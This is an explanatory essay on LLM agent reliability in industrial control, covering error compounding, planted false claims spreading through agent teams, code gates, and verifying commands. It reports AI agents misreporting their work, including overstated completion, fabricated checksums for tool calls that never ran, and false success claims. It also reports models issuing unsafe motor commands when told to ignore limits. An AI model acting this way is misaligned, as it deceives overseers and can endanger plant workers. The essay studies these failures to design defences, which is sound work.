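The AssetOpsBench traces showed that agents sometimes overstate what they have completed when they report back to the planner. An agent that reports success may therefore have left the right task unfinished or completed the wrong one, and the reports can look the same in both cases.

### The arithmetic of a long job

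Suppose that each step of a job goes wrong with probability p, and that a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all n steps succeed is then:

P(success) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% error rate, the formula gives a 20-step job a 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, chance of success, so nearly one job in five fails. Using the same formula and error rate, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Six Sigma Agent* that only 36.6% of 100-step jobs would succeed.

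If a check after every step catches and corrects 90% of the mistakes, the error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 20 steps without an uncorrected mistake rises to 0.999²⁰, or 98.0%. Few other improvements raise reliability as much, which is why engineers who build such systems put so much effort into checking steps.

But a check on each step can't repair a wrong plan, because every step may carry out that plan correctly. If q is the chance that the plan itself is wrong and c is the share of step errors that the check corrects, the formula becomes:

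P(success) = (1 − q) × (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

A 2% chance of a wrong plan reduces the 98.0% success rate to about 96.1%. Even perfect step checks would raise this only to 98%, because 2% of jobs start with a wrong plan. At 96.1%, wrong plans account for about half of all failures. To do much better, a plant needs to test the whole plan against facts that did not come from the planner.

Checks also stop jobs that have nothing wrong with them. If each step of a sound job has a 2% chance of setting off a false alarm, about 33% of sound 20-step jobs will be interrupted. To keep that figure below 5%, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.25%. A maintenance crew that sees a third of its sound jobs stopped by false alarms will soon look for a way around the check.

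These formulas are only a rough guide. They treat every uncorrected mistake as fatal, although agents recover from some, and they give a trivial database query the same weight as closing a valve. Their most serious flaw is that they assume errors are independent, which can make the estimates too low or too high. If most mistakes occur in a few confusing jobs, more of the other jobs finish without any, and 81.8% is too low an estimate of the share of perfect jobs. The formulas overstate reliability when several checks all miss the same mistakes, because extra checks help only when one may catch what another misses.

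### When one mistake defeats every check

Three independent checks that each miss 10% of errors will all miss a given error 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But in the pump example, the diagnosis, the schedule and the isolation list all took the pump number from the planner's order, so none of them could reveal the swap. The swap is a common-cause error, a single mistake that makes several agents or checks fail together because they all rely on the same wrong input.

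Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate the damage, the beta-factor model. Let m be the chance that one check misses an error, and let β (beta) be the share of those misses that come from a cause common to all the checks. For three checks:

P(all three miss) ≈ βm + ((1 − β)m)³

If m is 10% and only a tenth of the misses have a common cause, the result is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the figure for independent checks. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so a fourth or fifth check of the same kind would barely reduce it. Adding a check that reads a different source would reduce it more, because that lowers β.

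Voting among several models has the same weakness. *The Six Sigma Agent*, by Patel and colleagues at the company Lyzr, proposes running every small step on several language models at once and accepting the majority answer. If each model is wrong 5% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. This calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent, which Patel and colleagues justify by their use of different random seeds and sampling settings. It also assumes that when models are wrong, they rarely give the same wrong answer. Both assumptions are reasonable for slips in arithmetic, but they fail when all five models receive the same order with the wrong tag in it, because all five will choose pump 4. Reid and colleagues add that agents built on one language model tend to share its blind spots, and that even different models have overlapping training data.

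*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of common-cause error. The researchers tested six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy, each with three Qwen models, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They inserted a factual error either into the task description that all the agents shared or into what a single agent received. An error in the shared description, which corresponds to an error in a planner's order, lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An error given to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points.

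The largest of the three models was the most accurate in every arrangement before the errors were added, but it still lost between 21 and 33 points when all the agents shared the error. The arrangement made a large difference, at least for the 14-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages freely, but only from 34% to 28% where agents revised their work over a fixed number of rounds. Those starting scores are low, and the agents were answering quiz questions. Like all the experiments on spreading errors described here, this one used text or software rather than industrial equipment.

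Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how strongly an error would spread through a whole system. They measured how each agent responds in isolation to a faulty input, then combined these responses along the paths that messages take. Their predicted ranking of the test conditions correlated at 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the paths. The sizes of the effects were harder to predict than their order.

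The same approach helps after a failure, when someone has to find the agent that caused it. In tests where the researchers disabled one agent, picking the agent whose output changed most identified the disabled agent 43% of the time. Subtracting the change that each agent inherited from those above it raised this to 77%. In the pump example, an investigator who starts with the most visible harm will look first at the isolation agent, even though it did nothing wrong.

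### How much errors grow in a team of agents

In 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), an early landmark in research on these failures. According to the summary in *The Six Sigma Agent*, they annotated more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks and found 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. They also observed that one model working alone often did better than a team built from the same model. MAST gave later researchers a vocabulary for these failures, but it doesn't measure how far an error spreads.

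*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of team structure across 260 combinations of model, task and structure. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which newer ones have since replaced. The tasks came from six benchmarks covering web research, financial analysis, office work, software repair, command-line jobs and planning in the game Minecraft. Each team had the same tools and total text budget as a single agent. In the simplest team, several agents worked separately and the software joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator divided the task, cross-checked what the workers returned and combined it.

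The paper's best-known result is that errors grow 17.2 times in the team without coordination and 4.4 times in the team with a central coordinator. Readers could easily take this to mean 17 times as many wrong answers, and the paper encourages them to when it speaks of "unchecked error propagation". In fact it defines two different measures:

- Task-level error amplification is the team's failure rate divided by that of a single agent. A value of 1.2 means that the team fails 20% more often.
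- Trace-level error amplification estimates how much extra computing work results from failures of coordination, based on the amount of text the agents process.

The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level figures; at task level, Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, a single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, centralised teams 53.7%, and uncoordinated agents 63.0%, or 1.18 times the single-agent rate. The paper applies a single trace-level estimate for each structure to all six benchmarks, and in its statistical model this estimate had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.66).

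The losses on sequential planning are easier to interpret. In the Minecraft tasks, where an agent must craft an object in steps that depend on one another, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time. Every kind of team scored lower, by 39% to 70% in relative terms, and the centralised team scored 28.2%. The traces suggest that the centralised team did worse because it created unnecessary jobs and spent its limited budget on messages. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and finished. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe, a second the inventory and a third the crafting, although the first two jobs were unnecessary. On financial analysis, the centralised team did better than a single agent, scoring 63.1% against 34.9%, because several agents could read different documents at once.

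A maintenance job contains both kinds of work. Gathering evidence about a hot pump from sensors, manuals and old work orders resembles the financial task, while isolating the pump is a strict sequence in which each step depends on the last. The results suggest using several agents to gather evidence and a single agent, or preferably fixed code, to isolate the pump. However, this is an inference from a video game, and a team with a larger budget might have lost less.

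Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict how well a combination would perform. On combinations left out of the fit, it explained about 37% of the variation in success, or 41% with a better measure of the model's ability. It correctly predicted the best of the five structures in 87% of held-out cases. But a simpler formula, based only on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36% of the variation. The coordination measures added very little, so the formula is unsuitable for predicting the failure rate of a plant system.

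Teams in which a coordinator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while uncoordinated teams made 4.6% more. These figures measure how well a coordinator catches its workers' mistakes. The experiment included no check on how the coordinator divided the task, and in a maintenance system the coordinator is the planner.

### When the coordinator is wrong

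In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how an error spreads between agents by planting one false statement in the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work. The statement was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They ran the test in six widely used frameworks. In five of them, every agent repeated the claim or relied on it, including those acting as reviewers or quality inspectors.

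In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a false claim planted in the coordinator affected 100% of the agents. A false claim planted in a worker affected 9.7% of the agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. The coordinator is therefore good at filtering its workers' mistakes, but its own mistakes spread the furthest.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an equation borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let sᵢ(t) be the chance that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. Then:

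sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

Here β is the chance that a single exposure makes an agent adopt the claim (unrelated to the beta of the checks above), and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The product runs over the agents j whose messages agent i reads. For centralised teams the best fit was β = 0.67 and δ = 0. A worker that hears only from a mistaken coordinator then has a 67% chance of adopting the claim after one round, 89% after two and 96% after three. In the other structures δ was at most 0.025, so agents rarely dropped the claim after adopting it.

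Authority explains part of this. In a separate test of deliberate attacks, the researchers sent false claims as ordinary messages and checked whether they appeared in the final result. Bare claims rarely did, but the same kind of claim presented as company policy appeared in 85% to 100% of results in five of the six frameworks. A sub-agent receives the planner's order as an instruction, which is much closer to company policy than to a bare claim.

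Chains of agents can also reduce errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains in which two or three models in turn wrote and revised answers on ten general subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later models deleted or "corrected" true statements. Of the individual claims they followed, 35.2% were corrected at the next handoff, 21.3% survived as errors and 7.3% got worse.

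Part of the improvement comes from having a better model at the end of the chain. The averages in the paper imply that the main experiment always began with GPT-5.3, which had the worst score, and that the third model, when there was one, was LLaMA-3-70B, which had the best. But the order doesn't explain the whole fall in the score, because when Jamshidi and colleagues put GPT-5.3 last, the final score was still 0.326 or 0.338, well below the 0.417 they report for a single agent.

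Much of the disagreement among the three 2026 studies comes from their designs. Jamshidi and colleagues let errors arise naturally, showed every model the original question, and chose subjects that were common in training data, so a later model could check a draft about photosynthesis against what it had learned. Xie and colleagues planted a claim that the agents couldn't easily check, and put it where the agents receive instructions. Yu and colleagues varied how many agents received the error and found that this number affected its spread more than any other factor they report. The swapped pump tags resemble the two harmful cases. A model can't learn from training which of two identical pumps has a worn bearing today, and the original request ("find out which cooling-water pump needs work") doesn't contain the answer either.

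Errors that spread through messages can in principle be stopped by checking the messages. Xie and colleagues built a software layer that splits each message into single claims and compares them with a list of confirmed facts. It sends contradictory claims back to the agent that wrote them and can look up doubtful ones in a knowledge base. In three frameworks, its fastest setting kept the false claim out of the final result in 89% of runs and its strictest in 94%, compared with 32% when agents merely reviewed their own work. The strictest setting used about four and a half times as much text per successful run as self-review. When the layer could detect false claims but not block them, it kept the false claim out in 3.1% of runs, hardly better than the 2.2% with no defence. For the two pumps, even blocking would have worked only if the list of confirmed facts came from the vibration sensors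 and not from the planner.

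## Must the rules be enforced outside the planner?

A planner can break a rule whether or not the rule was in its instructions. Some engineers try to prevent this by improving the planner's grounding, expecting a model with the right facts about the plant to write a sound plan. Others assume that any planner will sometimes produce a bad command, so they put a gate between it and the equipment. A gate is fixed code outside the language model that allows or refuses each proposed action.

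Most designs use both grounding and a gate. Grounding mostly means writing better instructions, while a gate requires somebody to turn the plant's rules into code and keep that code connected to live data. If good grounding were enough, a plant could skip the gate.

### One planner under four conditions

Most evaluations add knowledge and enforcement together, so they can't show which of the two helped. In August 2026 a group at Arizona State University published an experiment that varies them separately. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, simulated a rescue mission in which a drone looks for a victim and a wheeled rover drives to the position that the drone reports. The planner (gpt-5.4-mini) never moves a robot itself. It writes a list of steps, each with a robot, one of that robot's skills and the arguments, and other software passes the steps on. The planner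 worked under four conditions:

1. Request only: the planner received no list of skills.
2. Skill list: it also received every robot's skills and the boundaries of the operating area.
3. Rules in the prompt: it also received the workflow rules, for instance that the rover must wait until the drone has found the victim. Nothing enforced them.
4. Gate: the planner received the same text as in condition 3, but code checked every step before it ran. A rejected plan could go back to the planner once.

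Each condition covered the same 20 missions, of which 12 were ordinary and eight contained a fault. In four of the faulty missions a robot was unavailable, in two the request gave a destination outside the operating area, and in two the drone's search produced no usable position. All missions ran live in the simulator. Brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Request only | Skill list | Rules in the prompt | Gate |
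|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that matched a real skill | 51% (37–65) | 96% (86–99) | 96% (86–99) | 96% (86–99) |
| Plans that could run | 25% (11–47) | 90% (70–97) | 90% (70–97) | 90% (70–97) |
| Invalid steps sent to a robot | 53% (39–67) | 23% (14–37) | 23% (14–37) | 0% (0–8) |
| Faulty missions blocked | 0% (0–32) | 0% (0–32) | 0% (0–32) | 100% (68–100) |

Grounding nearly eliminated invented actions, which had made up about half of the steps. Adding the workflow rules to the skill list changed none of these figures. Without the gate, all eight faulty missions sent their forbidden command, and in six of them a robot moved. Robots marked as unavailable still received orders, and a rover sent out of bounds kept driving until the five-minute limit ended the run. In the other two, the rover did not move, but only because its own navigation software rejected the malformed destination.

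Liu and colleagues put a fault into two out of every five missions and chose faults that no new plan could repair, so the 23% does not measure how often a well-informed planner goes wrong. The informed planner wrote a workable plan for every mission with a legal destination. Its two unworkable plans copied an illegal destination from the request. In two other missions, the drone's data went wrong only after the planner had finished. The remaining failures therefore came mostly from impossible requests and from facts that changed or arrived late, which better instructions could hardly have fixed. These failures still support using a gate, since a plant's condition also changes between planning and execution. The gate caught all eight faults, but it had a check for each kind, and with so few faults, its true catch rate for such faults could be as low as 68%.

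The group repeated the study using the real checking code and mock versions of two robots, a humanoid that loads objects and a four-legged robot that carries them. When the planner had no skill list, 9% of steps (3–22) matched a real skill, compared with 97% (85–100) when it had full instructions. The rate of invalid dispatches was 94% (81–98) when the planner had only the request, 29% (17–46) with the skill list, 26% (14–42) with the rules in the prompt and 0% (0–10) with the gate.

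To rule out better plans as the explanation for the gated runs' results, Liu and colleagues also saved one plan for each scenario and ran it with the gate on and off. With the gate off, 9 of 35 steps were invalid but still went to a robot, compared with none with the gate on. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because only the gate changed.

Liu and colleagues ran two trials on real robots, both with the request "bring me the red cube". In one, the humanoid handed the cube to a person standing nearby. When the person stood across the room, the humanoid loaded the cube onto the four-legged robot, which the gate held back until loading was complete. Liu and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from the two trials and describe no fault in either. The trials therefore show the gate letting sound plans through on real hardware. The evidence that it stops bad plans comes from simulated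 and mock robots.

### Why better-informed planners make more plausible mistakes

One request in the second study was to carry the red cube to "the rooftop helipad", which was not on the robots' map. Given only the request, the planner invented a skill that no robot had. Given the skill list as well, it chose a real skill but kept the helipad as the destination. Given full instructions, it sent the robot to "dropoff", a valid location that nobody had asked for.

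Any lookup catches the first two mistakes, because the skill or the place does not exist. The third passes, because the robot has a navigation skill and "dropoff" is on the map. A planner with a list of valid values tends to write steps that fit the list, so when a request doesn't fit, the planner may replace it with something that does. Liu and colleagues call this retrieval-induced substitution. They illustrate it but don't report how often it happens or how much it varies between models.

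The same could happen in a plant whose equipment register is out of date. Suppose a technician asks to isolate pump 7B, but the register lists only 7A because 7B is new. A planner without the register would write "7B" and the lookup would fail with an error message, but a planner with the register may write "7A", and the wrong pump is then isolated. A gate has to compare the command with the original request as well as the register to catch this.

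### Five checks, in order

The gate in the robot study runs five checks immediately before each step:

1. The action exists. The chosen robot must have the skill that the step calls for. This stops invented actions.
2. The arguments are valid and match the request. A destination must be on the map or inside the boundary, and the planner may not swap anything the user specified for another valid value. This is the check that refuses the trip to "dropoff".
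3. The step is next. The gate keeps its own copy of the approved sequence and crosses off each step when it authorises it, so a step cannot run early or twice.
4. The state of the equipment permits the action. The robot must be available, and the skill's other preconditions must hold.
5. Late values are available. Some arguments do not exist when the planner writes the plan, such as the victim's position. The plan contains a placeholder, and the gate fills it with the drone's published reading just before the rover leaves. If the reading is missing or isn't a number, the rover stays put.

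The order of the checks depends on what each one needs. For example, code must confirm that a skill exists before it can look up the skill's preconditions. For a cooling-water pump, the same sequence would confirm that the pump has a remote start command, that its number matches the request, that the valve-opening steps are complete, that nobody has locked the pump out, and that a fresh suction-pressure reading has arrived.

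Liu and colleagues generate the planner's instructions and the gate's checks from a single specification, so the two cannot diverge. However, sharing a specification makes a common-cause error possible. If the specification gives the wrong valve order, the planner will write that order and the gate will approve it.

Text filters fail at the fourth check. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of an operator who types "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The command is acceptable when the machine's light curtain (a beam that detects a person reaching in) is clear, and dangerous when something blocks it. A checker that reads only the command receives identical text in both cases, so it averages one correct answer out of two, whether it always gives the same answer or answers at random.

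The experiment used 15 such pairs, built from the rules of a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door, and tested four small open-weight language models as checkers. A pair counted only if both answers were correct. With the command alone, no model scored more than 1 out of 15. Adding the safety rules did not help. With the machine's current state added, the scores were 13, 11, 4 and 0. Ordinary code that applied the rules to the same state got all 15 pairs right, but the same rules had supplied the answer key, so this shows only that the information was sufficient.

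Simple accuracy would have hidden the problem. Given the command alone, one model denied everything and scored 66%, while another allowed everything and scored 34%, because the test contained more unsafe cases than safe ones. The models were far weaker than current ones, so their scores with state are weak evidence of what a leading model could do, but a stronger model would do no better without state. Taukoor and colleagues supplied clean, current readings and executed no commands, so they did not test what happens when the readings are old or wrong.

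### A closed list of actions

The first two checks are simplest when the planner cannot write free-form commands. Engineers instead write a typed action list, which specifies every action the planner may request and the kind of value each argument accepts. The planner chooses an action from the list and supplies the values. For example, "Set discharge pressure" might take a pump number from the register and a pressure between 2 and 6 bar.

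Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, a position paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, put this idea in formal terms. Their list has four parts:

F = (A, T, P, σ)

A is the finite set of actions, T the types of their parameters and P the policy rules. The function σ takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns either "allow" or "deny". The planner only proposes an action and its parameters. If σ returns "allow", a trusted program turns the proposal into the real tool call.

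Their theorem has three conditions: σ always gives the same answer to the same input, it contains no language model, and every action must pass through it. Then no output of the planner can cause an action that is missing from A or that σ denies. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions, but the guarantee holds whether the planner is weak or strong, and even if it has read malicious instructions hidden in a document, which is the case that most concerns Bhattarai and Vu.

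The guarantee covers authorisation but not safety. A person with permission to send email can send a harmful email, and an agent with permission to open a drain valve can open it at a bad moment unless a rule restricts when it may do so.

In a plant, the condition that every action passes through the gate is the most likely to fail. A typed list for the machine-tool agent that uses a mouse pointer could contain "click at these coordinates", but that entry would let the agent use any control the panel displays.

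Recommendations can go through a gate as well. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models' advice in industry, turns each recommendation into a record with fixed fields, including the diagnosis, the evidence, the checks already done and whether the action is reversible. Code compares the record with a versioned description of the plant. A record that fails a hard requirement gets no overall score, so a persuasive explanation cannot make up for a breached limit.

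### Motor commands at a synchrotron

The robot experiment used only one model. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study at Argonne National Laboratory, compared written rules with enforced rules on four models. It describes an agent at the laboratory's synchrotron, a ring-shaped machine that produces intense X-rays for experiments. The agent analyses X-ray data with 61 tools and can also move the motors that position equipment.

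Before a motor command leaves the server, fixed code checks five things:

- the target position lies within the software limits;
- the motor has not reached a physical limit switch;
- the move covers no more than half of the motor's range;
- the speed is permitted;
- a continuous "jog" movement does not last too long.

The team wrote 50 requests meant to provoke unsafe movements, such as an order to ignore all limits and move to position 999. They gave each request to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, for a total of 200 trials. With the rules only in the prompt, 15 trials produced an unsafe command, including at least one from each model. Nine of the unsafe commands were single moves that were too large, and four had targets out of range. With the rules in code, none of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command.

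Tripathi and colleagues describe the zero as true by construction, since the code blocks anything that breaks its limits and the motors were simulated. The 15 failures are more informative because they show that four capable models, given about 700 tokens of explicit safety instructions, still violated those instructions in 7.5% of trials designed to elicit violations. This rate doesn't estimate how often the models would fail in ordinary work, where few people ask for a motor's limits to be ignored.

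Tripathi and colleagues also found a failure that no motor check would reveal. The models reach the laboratory through a text-only relay server, which can drop a tool call without returning a result or an error to the planner. When asked to compare two calibrations, leading models returned a table of measurements, file sizes and a statement that the checksums matched, although the commands had never run and the files did not exist.

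The remedy is another piece of fixed code, which withholds a reply if it contains something that looks like a tool call but no tool ran during that turn. The code then prompts the model to resend the call in the correct format. After repeated failures, it reports that nothing ran. The code has to recognise several formats because GPT and Claude models write their calls differently, and it would miss a call in an unfamiliar format. In one case, a crystal-structure file had failed to download. Its path appeared in no tool's output, so the system reported the missing file and did not run the analysis. Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often calls went missing or how many the code caught.

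### What a stricter gate costs

A gate that refuses a command leaves an unfinished task that someone has to deal with. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this at the Harbin Institute of Technology in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*. Their agents work on engineering files, where they change designs, run simulations and replace the official version of a part. A mistake would reach a machine only later, when someone manufactured the part.

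One study compared two gates. The weaker one tracks file versions, keeps drafts separate and confirms that the official version has not changed before a draft replaces it. The stricter one adds engineering rules, such as requiring that the intended change appear in the file. An open-weight Qwen model attempted 72 task runs under each gate. A third of the runs were ordinary, a third had ambiguous requirements, and a third had conditions that changed during the run. A fixed program stood in for the design tools.

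| Outcome | Weaker gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 52 | 54 |
| Unsafe change accepted | 16 | 0 |
| Handed to a person | 4 | 18 |
| Total runs | 72 | 72 |

The stricter gate blocked all 64 unsafe attempts, while the weaker gate blocked 12 of 28. Agents made more attempts under the stricter gate, probably because a blocked agent tries again, and they used more than twice as much text. The gates made no difference in the ordinary tasks, where agents made no unsafe attempts and every run finished.

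With the stricter gate, there were 16 fewer unsafe changes, 14 more handovers to people and two more completed tasks. Most of the handovers happened because the model failed to repair its plan within the six-turn limit. When Wang and colleagues replaced the language model with a scripted agent, the same gate led to only 3 handovers in 72 runs. They did not study what people did with the tasks they received.

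They also warn that their own rules defined what counted as unsafe. A perfect score means the gate applied those rules correctly, but it doesn't measure protection against hazards the rules don't cover.

### Missing rules and wrong facts

Every result so far concerns hazards that somebody had foreseen. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, point out that rule-based checking is "structurally blind to everything else". Their system, SafeGate, is meant to reveal some of the hazards that its rules don't cover. A language model first lists the hazards in a command, based on the task, the surroundings and the person involved. Code then matches each hazard with a rule in a human-written library. If a severe hazard cannot be prevented, the gate rejects the command. If a hazard has no matching rule, the gate stops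 and prompts a person to write one.

For an approved command, the matched rules become a contract that specifies conditions that must hold throughout, conditions that must hold before a particular action, and conditions that halt the robot at once. This is a sensible way to handle a hazard that the model detects but the library lacks. A hazard that the model also misses still gets through, so the gate's coverage depends partly on a language model, even though the gate's decision does not. Running the plan in a simulator may expose some of these missed hazards.

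A complete set of rules can also fail because the gate receives wrong information. In another of the Harbin experiments, agents used real design software to modify metal brackets. Eighteen brackets became official versions even though the design tool had recorded that their mounting holes no longer met the requirements. The small program that passed the tool's results to the gate always reported "match", because its author had hard-coded that value. A separate audit script then passed 17 of the 18 because it misinterpreted the hole coordinates. In one bracket, the centre of a hole lay about half a millimetre beyond the edge of the plate.

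The error was in a few lines of connecting code, not in the gate's logic. A plant would need such code for every type of machine. The code needs its own tests, including some that check whether the gate receives a failure the tool reports.

### Old readings and missing readings

A gate's decision is only as current as the readings it uses. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), one of the few studies with a real machine, describes an agent that operates equipment for coating mirrors with thin films. The state that the agent reads can be out of date, and the interface can be absent, both without warning. Timestamping every reading and refusing old ones would catch out-of-date state, as long as the timestamp comes from the sensor.

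Readings can also change between the check and the action. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this stale authorisation and illustrates it with a software budget of 10 credits. Two agents each request one credit when 9 have already been spent. Each check is correct for that total, so both requests are approved and the total reaches 11.

In a more serious case, a rule allows an agent to stop one cooling-water pump only while the other is running. Two agents ask at the same moment, one to stop pump 3 and the other to stop pump 4. Both pumps are running, so the gate approves both requests and cooling stops. To prevent this, the gate has to reserve the second pump while it handles the first request, or the check has to be repeated at the moment of execution, which an interlock in the PLC can do. Human approval lengthens the delay between the check and execution,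 possibly by minutes.

When a reading is missing, the gate can hold the command or treat the reading as a pass. Wang and colleagues tested both options by removing required information at random. When each of four required items had a 20% chance of being missing, the gate held 55.5% of the sound changes, all of which went ahead once the data returned. When the gate treated missing items as passes, it let through 48 of 200 hazardous changes, compared with none when it held changes with missing items. Holding is the safer choice for a design file. In a plant with unreliable sensors, however, it would cause constant stoppages, and for some equipment waiting is itself a hazard.

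### A permitted action on the wrong machine

The closest measurement of a wrong-machine error comes from business software. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested a GPT-4o-mini agent that manages customer records, running each of 25 scenarios once. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to change John's phone number, but the database contained three clients named John.

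With the agent's own safety layer switched off, the application's ordinary permission checks still stopped all but two violations. In one, the agent added a note to the wrong client, and in the other it applied incorrect data to the wrong record. Neither broke a rule that the application checked, because the user had permission to make the change, the data had the right format and the client existed.

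With the safety layer on, the software listed the matching clients and asked the user to choose. This worked in three of the four ambiguous cases, and the fourth ended without changing any records. No wrong record was changed in any scenario. The agent also completed 23 tasks, up from 17 without the layer. One reason is that the layer returned specific errors the model could act on, such as a missing email address, whereas the application alone returned only "failed". This is evidence against the common assumption that every check slows the work down, but it is weak evidence because it comes from 25 single trials with an old, small model.

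Asking the user works when the request is visibly ambiguous. A gate with the five checks above would let the swapped pumps through, because pump 4 exists, the original request specified no pump, and pump 3 is running. To catch the swap, the gate would need a further rule that compares the work order with each pump's vibration sensor.

### Checking what the command did

After a gate approves a command, something must confirm that the command worked. On the mirror-coating machine, a tool reports success as soon as the control software accepts the request. If an interlock then blocks the request, only an event log shows it. In one case the software accepted a command in the wrong format, discarded it and logged nothing, so the agent proceeded as if a power supply were on when it was off. An abort command also returns immediately, but the shutdown takes about 30 seconds, so an agent that relied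 on that reply would send a technician in before the shutdown had finished.

That study's remedy is to follow every command with a second call that reads the device's actual state. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) generalizes this pattern. Each action has a matching check that only reads, so software can repeat the check without side effects. The check returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" matters for equipment that responds slowly, since a valve that needs 20 seconds to close has not failed if it is still closing after five.

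Enforcing the rules outside the planner matters even more after a lost connection, because the agent cannot tell whether its command ran, and sending it again could repeat the action. The mirror-coating software therefore resends only requests to read data, and the agent must check the machine's state before deciding what to do.

Fixed code should run these checks, because agents are poor at noticing failures that return no error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. In 26.8% of trials, they reported problems that did not exist. A prompt that asked for a check after each call did not close the gap between the first two rates.

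Agents that operate robots show the same weakness. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of such agents, the coding agent Claude Code announced success in 82.1% of the runs that it had failed, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 70.9%. The camera images they had already received often showed the failure. A fresh copy of a model, given only the final images, recognised about 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. The model that judged Codex's runs was the one Codex itself used, so a separate check can help even without a better model.

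Choosing what to measure is as important as checking a second time. Some analyses at the synchrotron fit a crystal structure to the X-ray data from a starting guess. Tripathi and colleagues note that such a fit can report success and return a value close to the guess, so a completed run doesn't show that the fit found anything. Similarly, after a command to start a pump, the controller's status bit may only repeat the command. Motor current shows the motor is drawing power, and a flow meter downstream shows water is moving. Only the flow meter would reveal a broken coupling or a closed valve.

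## Can a simulation reject a bad plan before it runs?

A gate can check whether a temperature setpoint is within its permitted range, but not whether the plant can reach it. If the cooling valve is already fully open, the temperature may keep rising after the gate approves the command. To predict this, engineers simulate how the plant will respond over the next few minutes. A digital twin is a simulation that is kept up to date with the plant's data, so a trial run can start from the current tank levels and temperatures.

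Researchers at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg placed a digital twin between language-model agents and two process plants. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) applies this setup to fault-tolerant control, which means keeping a process running safely after part of it has failed. Both plants were also simulated, so no command reached a physical machine.

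### A worn pump, from detection to command

One of the plants copies a laboratory rig in Hamburg that mixes liquids. Three tanks fill, and a central pump then empties them one after another into a fourth. A bypass line with its own pump provides a second route. The control logic is a state machine, which lists the permitted states ("fill tank 1", "empty tank 2"), the transitions between them, and the condition for each transition. For example, the plant may stop filling a tank only when the level sensor shows that it is full.

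Suppose the central pump wears out halfway through a batch. The system then works through these steps:

1. Monitoring: ordinary code compares levels, pressures and flows with their normal values and raises a fault. The researchers assumed that this step also identifies the faulty part correctly.
2. Planning: a language model (the planner) receives the relevant piece of the state machine from a knowledge graph and chooses the next state, in this case one that uses the bypass.
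3. Commands: another language model, the action agent, looks up which valves and pumps that state needs and lists them.
4. Simulation: the twin starts from the plant's current condition, with the same pump fault switched on, and runs the listed commands.
5. Validation: fixed rules check whether the simulated plant reached an acceptable state in time, stayed within its limits and satisfied its interlocks.
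6. Revised prompt: if a rule fails, the system adds the reason to the prompt of whichever agent has to change its answer, and that agent tries again. The researchers call this reprompting.
7. Handover: if no plan passes within the time allowed, a separate safety system takes over.

Language models do the creative work in steps 2 and 3, and may write the feedback in step 6 when no prepared text fits. Ordinary code makes every decision to approve or reject.

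### Extra commands and wrong plans

The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten for each fault, in the mixing plant and in a chemical reactor.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: central pump failed | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: central pump degraded | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing: pipe clogged | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing: leak | 10 | 10 |
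| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: outlet pump degraded | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck | 10 | 4 |

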